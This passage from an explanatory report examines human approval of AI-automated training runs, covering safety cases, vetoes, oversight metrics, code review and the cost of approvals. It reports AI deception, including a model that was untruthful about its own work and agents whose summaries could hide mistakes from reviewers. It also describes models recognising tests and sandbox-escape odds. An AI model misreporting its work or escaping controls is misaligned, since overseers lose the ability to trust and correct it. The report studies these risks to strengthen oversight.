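5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company follows a prepared plan to pause every affected run immediately.

The leaders in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

Much of the supporting evidence would come from records of the model's behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to block the run if the rate crosses a set threshold. OpenAI also recommends storing transcripts so that nobody can edit them. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a company should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating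 data or grading other models, so that it can remove the effects.

OpenAI calls the full version an aspiration, and an example shows why. Suppose a safety case claims that the model can't escape its sandbox, and the evidence is that test agents made 3,000 independent attempts and failed every time. By the 3/n rule, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If the model works on a million tasks during the run and tries to escape on one in a thousand, it will make 1,000 attempts. At a 0.1% success rate, one of them would succeed on average. The model also becomes more capable during the run, so a test result from the start may not hold at the end. For this reason, OpenAI suggests attacking the sandbox with checkpoints from frontier runs.

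The individual vetoes would make reviews stricter than under the company's older rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards, but lets company leadership reject its recommendations. With the vetoes, the head of safety could hold up a run alone. If each of three reviewers independently caught half of all serious mistakes, together they would catch 87.5%. If each also wrongly rejected 10% of good runs, together they would hold up 27% of them. In practice their judgments would not be independent, because all three would be reading the same document and could all miss a problem it left out.

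thezvi doubts whether the proposal would be enough, but thinks that fully implementing it would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes that the company had introduced. The post also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, or from internal to external deployment. All of a model's training falls within the research stage, so those reviews wouldn't stand between a small run and a large one, or between pre-training and RL.

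The September guidelines don't fill this gap for pre-training because they cover only RL. An agent that managed a pre-training run would still come under OpenAI's monitoring of internal deployment, which now includes every internal use of frontier models with tools. But that monitoring checks for misconduct and isn't designed to determine whether a permitted change to the learning rate was a good idea, or who should have approved it.

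### Company policies and the law

An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three leading companies' policies and found that they already set conditions for halting development if a company's safeguards were not good enough. The policies also usually called for testing a model's dangerous abilities during training, as well as before and after deployment.

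Anthropic has since weakened its commitment. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June, Anthropic likewise wrote that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It still paused some RL environments that summer, so a company without a binding rule may still stop, but it is harder for outsiders to predict when.

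Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on safety-case reviews once a model reaches certain danger thresholds. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews from public launches to large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced AI research abilities. An internal deployment review could cover letting a model manage a training run, but it isn't an approval step for training the model itself.

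OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers more of training. It requires safeguards during development if a model crosses a Critical threshold, even if the company has no plans to deploy it. OpenAI restricted Astra in August after preliminary evidence that the model might have crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. But these policies deal with dangerous abilities, so they wouldn't require anyone to stop a run because an agent had chosen poor data or because nobody understood a change it had made.

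The law is even weaker on who may approve a training run. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. It doesn't require outside approval of a training run or an independent audit. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from development, but it doesn't require approval for training either.

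OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies both laws. Its risk processes cover models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. They probably wouldn't cover an honest mistake by an agent during pre-training.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki, the chief scientist, wants to turn commitments such as the Preparedness Framework into mandatory standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce. Under OpenAI's guidelines, he is one of the people who could veto a run, so he is asking for a check on decisions that are partly his.

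### The oversight gap

Giving people a veto doesn't ensure that they know when to use it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. They call the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets the oversight gap. In symbols,

$$G = D - A,$$

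where $D$ is the oversight needed and $A$ is the oversight achieved. A company's capacity for oversight, meaning its expertise, staff time and tools, limits $A$ but does not guarantee it. A company with plenty of skilled reviewers can still skip the review to save time.

Automation can widen the gap. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions for people to check. If AI research speeds up, each decision may also matter more, since the next model could be a bigger step from the last. A company may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from writing code and running experiments themselves. Anthropic quotes an employee describing days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only one person's remark, but someone in that position would struggle to judge an agent's explanation of a failed run.

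Automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave far more detailed records than people do, and a company can watch them continuously, which no employee would accept. More capable agents may make fewer mistakes. AI tools can help check the work, and researchers who spend less time writing code could spend more time reviewing it. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers might instead spend that time making models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

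Only evidence can settle which effect is larger, and Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics to help collect it. Some, such as the number of researchers and capital's share of research spending, track automation. Five are directly relevant to oversight, and the right-hand column below lists ways a company could apply them to a large run.

| Metric | Possible use for a large run |
|---|---|
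| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Count how many launches, data changes and restarts an agent proposed or decided |
| AI permission lists | List what an agent can start, change or stop without a person |
| Researcher time allocation | Record how many hours people spent reading code and graphs |
| Oversight effectiveness retrospectives | Go back to past approvals and count the faults that reviewers missed |
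| AI subversion incidents | Count attempts to get around limits on the run |

Chan and colleagues think the first three are the easiest for companies to start with and the retrospectives take the most work. The retrospectives are also the most informative about large runs, because a company could use them to estimate the catch rate, which determines whether a review is worthwhile. The metrics work best together. For example, greater use of agents in important decisions would be more worrying if people were also finding more defects in the agents' work.

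Some of this information is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share it confidentially with auditors or governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. A list of agents' permissions seems a modest request, since a company has to set those permissions anyway.

### Code review as a bottleneck

Anthropic has published the clearest evidence that people are struggling to keep up. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company says human code review became a new bottleneck. It warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they may better reflect reviewers' workload, since reviewers have to read unnecessary lines too.

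If checking one engineer's daily code took a colleague 45 minutes in 2024, checking eight times as much with the same care would take six hours. The colleague would have little time left for other work, while their own agents produced just as much code for someone else to read. The team could wait for reviews, read less carefully, or have machines do some of the reading.

Anthropic already gives some of the reading to its automated Claude reviewer. The bugs behind past claude.ai incidents, about a third of which this reviewer would have caught in the company's test, had escaped the earlier checks, so it is a real improvement. But if engineers merge eight times as much code with the same rate of serious bugs, and people catch the same share as before, the number that escape would still be

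$$8 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 5.3$$

times as high. To keep the number constant, the automated reviewer would have to catch seven in eight.

The real increase is probably smaller, because much of the extra code may be simple or never cause an incident. Claude also fixes bugs. In April 2026 it shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that this work would have taken a person four years.

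The one-third figure might not hold for bugs that Claude introduces. Anthropic describes the test as Claude catching mistakes that its engineers had missed, but Claude now writes most of the company's code, and a reviewer built on the same model may share the writer's blind spots. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of false alarms. If most warnings were wrong, people would have even more text to check.

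None of these bugs came from training runs, which have their own kinds of faults. An automated reviewer could catch a mistake like Argonne's frozen parameters, for instance by noticing that the updates were too small for the number format. It would be less useful for problems that appear only when hundreds of machines run the same code together.

### Formal and informed approval

People have enough time to approve large runs because a company makes so few of them, but they may not know enough about the work that went into each one. Suppose a team has merged 20,000 code changes since its last large run, most of them by agents. If ten people each spend two hours reviewing the new run, their combined time comes to 3.6 seconds per change, so they have to rely on tests, earlier reviews and summaries.

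An approval is formal once the right person has said yes, but it is informed only if that person understands enough to recognize a good reason to say no. A reviewer needs answers to some basic questions but doesn't need to know every line of code. Each question can be answered with evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own description.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Independent evidence |
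|---|---|
| What differs from the last run that worked? | A comparison of code, data and settings that ordinary software generates |
| How many variants did the agent try before choosing this one? | The job scheduler's log |
| Did the gain hold as models got larger? | Results at every size, including the failed tests |
| Has anyone changed the test data? | A digital fingerprint taken before the work began |
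| What may the agent change without asking? | The permissions that the cluster enforces |
| What would show that the run is failing? | A forecast written before the launch |

The scheduler's log is easy to overlook, but it would show, for example, that an agent reporting a lower loss had tried 300 other changes and kept only the best result.

The problem gets worse when the agent that proposes the run also writes the summary on which people judge it. Let $s$ be the chance that the summary mentions a serious mistake in the plan, and $r$ the chance that reviewers recognise the mistake once they have read about it. If they see nothing else, they catch a fraction

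$$c = s\,r.$$

If 5% of the agent's launches contain a mistake that wastes ten days of cluster time, a launch review that keeps the cluster waiting has to catch at least 17% of those mistakes to save as much time as it takes. If reviewers recognise half of the mistakes they read about, the summary they read has to include at least 34% of them.

An honest agent could still fall well short of that. It will usually fix the mistakes it notices before it asks for approval, so the ones left in the plan are mostly mistakes it doesn't know about and can't include in a summary. It could also list a serious problem among trivial ones, as in the shadow evaluations.

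A model can also be dishonest about its work. GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't always truthful with users about what it had done, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. OpenAI found the problem by testing for it and chose not to ship the model, but a reviewer with only a summary could not have detected it.

Checking some of the statements in a summary against the original records helps a little. If a summary contains 40 statements and two are false, someone who checks ten at random has a 44% chance of finding at least one of them. Checking twenty raises this to 76%. But even checking all 40 won't reveal what the agent left out of the summary.

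To find omissions, someone has to start from the original records and look for reasons to stop the run. OpenAI's dissent report is meant to do this. It will work better if its writer can run their own tests and their promotion doesn't depend on the run. The writer will probably need an agent to help search the records, and a model from a different developer would be less likely to repeat the first agent's errors. Few companies would want to give a competitor's model access to their training code, but they could use an older or separately trained model of their own.

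The forecast is useful because people can check it without understanding the code. Suppose the plan predicts a loss between 1.89 and 1.91 on the tenth day, and the actual loss is 1.94. The agent may report that the run is healthy and offer a plausible explanation. A person who has read nothing else can still see that the forecast was wrong, and can pause the run until someone other than the agent finds out why.

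## How much does human control slow AI research?

Each approval before a training run launches takes time, and so does pausing the run until someone has explained a wrong forecast. These waits probably make up a small share of total research time for now, because the training runs themselves take so long. That share will grow if agents speed up the rest of AI research while people take as long as before.

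### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job. If a share $p$ of the job becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

This factor stays below $1/(1-p)$ however large $s$ is. For example, if half of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can never become more than twice as fast.

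An invented company needs 90 days of research for its next model, 90 days for the training run, and 3 days in total for people to approve the launch and any major changes. The run length is realistic, since training runs can take three months or more according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The table shows how the company's cycle changes as parts of it get faster.

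| What gets faster | Research | Run | Approvals | Whole cycle | Speed-up | Approvals' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 days | 90 days | 3 days | 183 days | 1 | 1.6% |
| Research, 10 times | 9 days | 90 days | 3 days | 102 days | 1.8 | 2.9% |
| Research and run, 10 times | 9 days | 9 days | 3 days | 21 days | 8.7 | 14% |
| Research and run, 100 times | 0.9 days | 0.9 days | 3 days | 4.8 days | 38 | 63% |

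In the second row, abolishing approvals would shorten the cycle from 102 days to 99. The company would gain far more by shortening the run. Approvals seriously slow the cycle only in the last two rows, where the run takes days instead of months.

Three days is also a generous allowance, since a two-hour launch review like the one estimated earlier would take less than 3% of that time. Even in the third row, two hours would add only about 0.5% to the cycle.

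Research continues while a model trains, although the example assumes it stops. If research on the next model fully overlapped with the current run, the company would finish a model every 93 days whether or not it had agents. Faster research would add more improvements to each model but wouldn't let the company finish models sooner.

### Approving every experiment

Requiring approval for small experiments would slow research far more. Suppose the research in the third row is a chain of 200 experiments, each depending on the one before, and agents have cut each to about an hour. If every experiment waits an average of three hours for a person, counting nights, the waits add 25 days. The cycle grows from 21 days to 46, and the speed-up falls from 8.7 to 4.

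Hiring more reviewers would shorten the waits, but perhaps not for long. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems can do expert-level research, one leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least a million top researchers, assuming running costs like today's. If a million agents each asked for one approval a day, a thousand reviewers working eight-hour days would have 29 seconds for each request, which is too short to judge an experiment.

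A company could instead approve a budget and a purpose for a whole batch of experiments, and let the agents choose the details. The number of approvals would then depend on the number of batches, not the number of experiments. Humans would give up control over individual experiments, but most of these are too small to justify a human check anyway.

### Compute and training time

AI research would still require experiments if no people were involved. In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine an extreme case, described in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). Every employee gets 30 AI copies with the same skills, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person. This gives the company 900 times as much mental labour. It has enough computers to run the copies, but only its usual supply for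 experiments. The company is fully automated, so no work waits for human approval.

The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were. Most saw the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computers, so extra labour wouldn't speed things up enormously.

At the low end of this range, 900 times the labour only doubles the pace of research, which by Amdahl's law means that about half of the time goes on things that labour can't speed up. At the high end, the pace rises twentyfold and only about 5% of the time goes on such things. Human approval would matter much more at the high end. Three days of approvals would add 3% to a 180-day cycle that had shrunk to 90 days, but 33% to one that had shrunk to 9.

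The five researchers expected agents to help small experiments more than large ones, because small experiments are often limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code. Large runs have fewer bugs left to fix, since teams usually find them at smaller scales first. Agents might also save computing power by designing better experiments and stopping hopeless ones early, but the researchers disagreed about how much this would help.

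The sample was small, with five people from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. They also answered before today's agents existed. However, a larger set of interviews, conducted with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, had similar results. *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that limits on computing came up in 11 of these interviews and limits on data in 5.

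One of the 25, who worked at a leading AI company, also called human time a "massive binding constraint" on current progress, but expected the constraint to disappear once models could evaluate their own work well enough. However, this constraint includes all the time people spend on research, and very little of that time goes to approving large runs. A company could automate nearly all the other work and keep the approvals.

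#### How much computing do experiments need?

The answer matters most for a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that years of progress take months or less, even without better chips. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that this could not happen if experiments needed proportionally more computing as the largest training runs grew. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether experiments need that much more. Researchers may learn little about what works at the largest scale from experiments that use little computing, but they can already make some forecasts from very small models, and AI systems might find better ways to do so.

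If experiments have to grow, the speed of research will depend mainly on how long the large tests take, and a few hours of human review before each one will add little delay. If tiny experiments turn out to be enough, research could become very fast, and a rule requiring a person to approve each experiment would quickly become the main constraint.

#### Retraining

Each new generation of models usually needs a new training run. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a spreadsheet model to estimate how much retraining would slow such an explosion. If the first run takes 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than ten months unless the spreadsheet's inputs are very extreme. If the first run takes 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long and lasts more than seven months.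 Forethought, which published this work in 2025, calls it a rough research note and has less confidence than usual in its methods.

In this model, retraining slows progress but doesn't stop it, and human approval would slow it less. For example, if the ten months contained ten training runs, three days of approvals for each run would add one month.

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that possible workarounds could allow a runaway feedback loop even though training from scratch takes months and many experiments are expensive. Chan and colleagues mention that a company could keep improving the same model after pre-training, or find methods that reach a given level of ability with less training, but they say it is unclear how far either can go.

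Both workarounds would make human approval slow research more. A company that replaced one long pre-training run with many short rounds of RL would have to approve the start of more runs, with less time between them. OpenAI's proposed safety cases, which cover every frontier RL run, would therefore slow such a company much more than one that trained a new model twice a year.

### Forecasts of AI research without people

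In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement.

Clark mainly argues that AI research rarely needs brilliant ideas. Researchers mostly take a system that works, scale up some part of it, see what breaks, fix it and scale it up again. He thinks AI can already do much or perhaps all of the engineering in this loop. As evidence, he cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can rerun the code behind published papers and answer questions about the results. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, where agents train small open models to do well on particular tests, the best agents scored 25% to 28% in spring 2026, compared with 51% for versions that companies' own researchers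 trained.

Clark acknowledges that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas. He also expects the first demonstration to involve a smaller model, because leading models cost much more and depend on the hard work of many people. His forecast is therefore less certain for large runs than for AI research in general.

Companies may keep people in charge of AI research even if AI can do it without them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish automatability, meaning that AI could do the research as well as people at the same cost, from automation, meaning that it actually does. Regulation, slow adoption or a company's decision to keep its approval points could keep people involved after the research becomes automatable.

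Clark himself gives a reason to keep human checks. If a method for making models behave as intended works 99.9% of the time, it has about a 95% chance ($0.999^{50}$) of working for 50 generations in a row and about a 61% chance of working for 500. If people checked each generation and caught half of the failures, the chance over 500 generations would rise to about 78%.

#### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

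In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert predicts "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to its own development but friction keeps progress closer to linear than exponential. He expects people to keep control of computing budgets, and he also gives technical reasons against runaway progress.

The first reason is that agents do best when they have a single number to improve, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training comes from gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging the model elsewhere. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of models, but it never changed his job.

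Claude Sonnet 5 made good progress on ten behavioural faults at once, which is some evidence against this point. But people chose the faults and how to score them.

Lambert's second reason is that adding agents brings diminishing returns. Copies of the same model tend to propose similar solutions, and a person can think of only so many tasks for them. Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents proposed similar solutions unless people assigned them different directions, which an agent may also learn to do. If agents can divide up 90% of a project but the other 10% has to happen in sequence, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 5.3 times with ten agents, 9.2 with a hundred, and just under 10 with ten thousand.

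If Lambert is right, the judgement of a few good researchers will increasingly limit progress. Formal approvals would take little time compared with the work those researchers already do, but the same people would have to give them, so a company would have good reason to save its best reviewers for large runs.

#### People and AI improving together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta's AI research group argue that people and AI working together will make progress faster and more safely than AI alone. They reject full automation as a goal and want developers to train models specifically to collaborate on research, from choosing problems to analysing errors, and to build benchmarks that measure how well models collaborate.

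The argument about speed rests on people and AI being good at different things. Weston and Foerster point out that past breakthroughs took researchers much effort and many dead ends, and expect a good AI collaborator to shorten that search. The argument about safety is that people who take part at every step have more chances to change the direction of the research, while a fully autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal.

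Their position paper reports no experiments, and other evidence on speed is mixed. In Anthropic's test of research decisions, models often improved on a person's bad choices but rarely on good ones, so someone who could tell good choices from bad would benefit from having both the person and the model. But agents fixing behavioural faults did no better with starting ideas from researchers than with their own. People seem to add most where trial and error is slow, as in pre-training.

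Weston and Foerster also expect AI to surpass people in more and more areas. As it does, the argument that collaboration is faster will weaken, and the case for collaboration will have to depend more on safety.

The collaboration they describe takes much more human time than an approval point, because people would help design and interpret the experiments. It would also make approvals better informed, because someone who had spent three months working on the experiments wouldn't depend on an agent's summary.

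### How much has AI research sped up?

The measured acceleration has so far been modest. In its April 2026 report accompanying Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the speedup from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace of progress. The gains were mainly in engineering, not research judgement. In June, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up the company's work but could not yet design and develop its own successor autonomously, and that reaching that point was not inevitable.

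This seems hard to reconcile with the eightfold rise in how much code Anthropic's engineers merge. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, explains the difference by pointing out that coding is only part of a researcher's job, and researchers are only one input to AI progress.

For the first step, let $M$ be the increase in code and $\beta$ the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. A standard economic model gives the increase in a researcher's total output as

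$$U = M^{\beta}.$$

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, then $U$ is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. This estimate would be too low if AI also helped with work other than coding, and too high if the extra code is less useful than the old code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

The second step uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, in which the overall pace is roughly $U^{0.55}$ times the increase in computing raised to the power of 0.45. The table shows the results for several estimates, with the amount of computing held constant.

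| Basis for the estimate | Increase in a researcher's output | Increase in the overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's own median estimate | 4 | 2.1 |
| Eight times as much code, all equally useful | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 2.5 times as much useful code | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The last row follows from an objection by Nate Rush, also of METR. Rush agrees that AI could plausibly have doubled a researcher's output, but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. If AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and half of the new code is nearly worthless, an eightfold rise in code amounts to about 2.5 times as much useful work. Kwa thinks such effects would have to be very large to bring the increase in a researcher's output below twofold. Anthropic could help settle the disagreement by measuring how useful the added code is.

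Only the first row exceeds Anthropic's threshold of two, which is another reason to think its staff overestimated their gains. None of the rows suggests that human approval of large runs is a major constraint. A pace of 1.8 times happens to match the second row of the cycle table, where approvals took about 3% of the time.

These estimates may already be out of date, because Claude's role in Anthropic's research grew sharply between March and August by the company's own index. They also leave out growth in computing power. According to Kwa, it triples every year, which by Greenblatt's formula would multiply the pace of research by a further 1.6 each year even if AI did not help researchers.

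#### Can the gains feed on themselves?

A one-off speed-up matters less than whether each better model makes the next one easier to build. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would speed up even if outside inputs such as human labour or training compute did not grow.

They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition has three parts:

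$$r \times e \times k > 1.$$

- $r$ is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1, because they estimate that both have roughly tripled each year.
- $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point.
- $k$ links better algorithms to the ECI. Its value is about 6.5, which means that halving the computing needed for a given result is worth about 4.5 points.

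The threshold for $e$ is therefore $1/6.5$, or about 15%. At that level, one extra point makes research 15% more productive. This eventually makes algorithms about 15% better, which adds about one more point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that $e$ has recently been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at the start and had increased it fourfold by the end, the gain per point was $4^{1/16}-1$, or about 9%. At that rate, one extra point leads to slightly more than half a point of further progress, so the feedback adds to the gains but eventually fades. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to increase roughly tenfold over those 16 points.

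The fourfold increase is the Anthropic staff's own estimate. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, which would put $e$ even further below the threshold, but they also think $e$ is rising as models improve.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Their figure for $r$ uses an older estimate that algorithms get three times as efficient each year. They also list a 2026 estimate of ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. One estimate for pre-training at the largest scales, 2.5 times a year, raises the threshold to about 18%.

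In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues lean further towards expecting such an acceleration. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research effort. They calculate that progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI research became fully automated, those returns held and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks, and three days of approvals would take up about 9% of that time.

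Acceleration can also stall when AI improves only some of the parts that a model depends on. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes whose compute requirements add together. If AI vastly reduces one requirement but not the other, the total falls quickly at first and then barely changes, as in Amdahl's law. They call this a growth spurt. Human approval would limit the speed of research in much the same way, except that a company could remove this limit whenever it liked.

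### Competition

A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed predicts that once AI can run the whole research process, people will be the bottleneck and companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means". Each company might prefer that all of them kept human approvals, but fear that a rival would gain a lead by dropping them.

The size of that lead depends on how long the runs take. Two companies might be identical except that one spends three days per cycle on approvals and the other spends none. If research is ten times as fast as before but the run still takes 90 days, the company without approvals will be about 11 days ahead after a year. If the run takes only 9 days, it will have completed 20 cycles in that year, and its rival 17. Cunningham and colleagues warn that during rapid acceleration, even small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences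 in capability.

The slower company could close most of this gap without giving up control. If it cut approval time from three days to two hours, it would fall less than a tenth of a cycle behind over the year. It would also waste less time on failed runs.

This second advantage is smaller for shorter runs, however. In the earlier launch example, a mistake wasted 10 days of a 60-day run, or a sixth of it. If an agent makes a mistake that wastes the same share of the run in 5% of launches, and reviewers catch half of these mistakes, a review saves an average of nine hours on a 90-day run but less than one hour on a 9-day run. A two-hour review that holds up the cluster therefore saves time overall only on runs longer than about 20 days. For shorter runs, a company that cared only about its own schedule would drop the review or do it while another job was using the cluster. The strongest remaining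 reason to make a run wait would be the harm that a dangerous model could do to other people, which doesn't shrink with the length of the run.

### Slowing down on purpose

Some of the people who run these companies now say that progress is too fast, despite the competitive argument against delay. In September 2026, the same month Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposes outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but the other two steps depend on other companies and governments.

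Chan and colleagues argue that a slower pace could help because institutions would have more time to adapt and developers would have more time to find faults in their models. It could also help because some defences involve steps that AI can't speed up. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time.

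Slower progress also has disadvantages, including delays to new medical treatments. A government with the power to slow AI research could misuse that power, for instance by holding back every company except one it favoured.

Approval points would do little to slow AI progress by themselves. In the 102-day cycle, three days of approvals slow progress by about 3%, which gives society almost no extra time to adapt. To halve the pace, someone would have to hold each run for more than three months. Approvals could affect the pace much more if people used them to refuse or postpone runs, but a reviewer who only checks whether a run is ready has no reason to do that. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider explicit limits on how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period, or conditions that a company must meet before continuing development.

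Such limits would work only if competitors could check that everyone was following them. One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that checking compliance with firm limits on AI research would be "a nightmare". Large training runs should be easier to monitor than research in general, because each one occupies a big data centre for weeks or months. Chan and colleagues propose closer oversight of data centres used for automated AI research, with ways to pause particular jobs. But if better methods let companies train equally capable models in a few days on fewer machines, those runs would be much harder for outsiders to spot.
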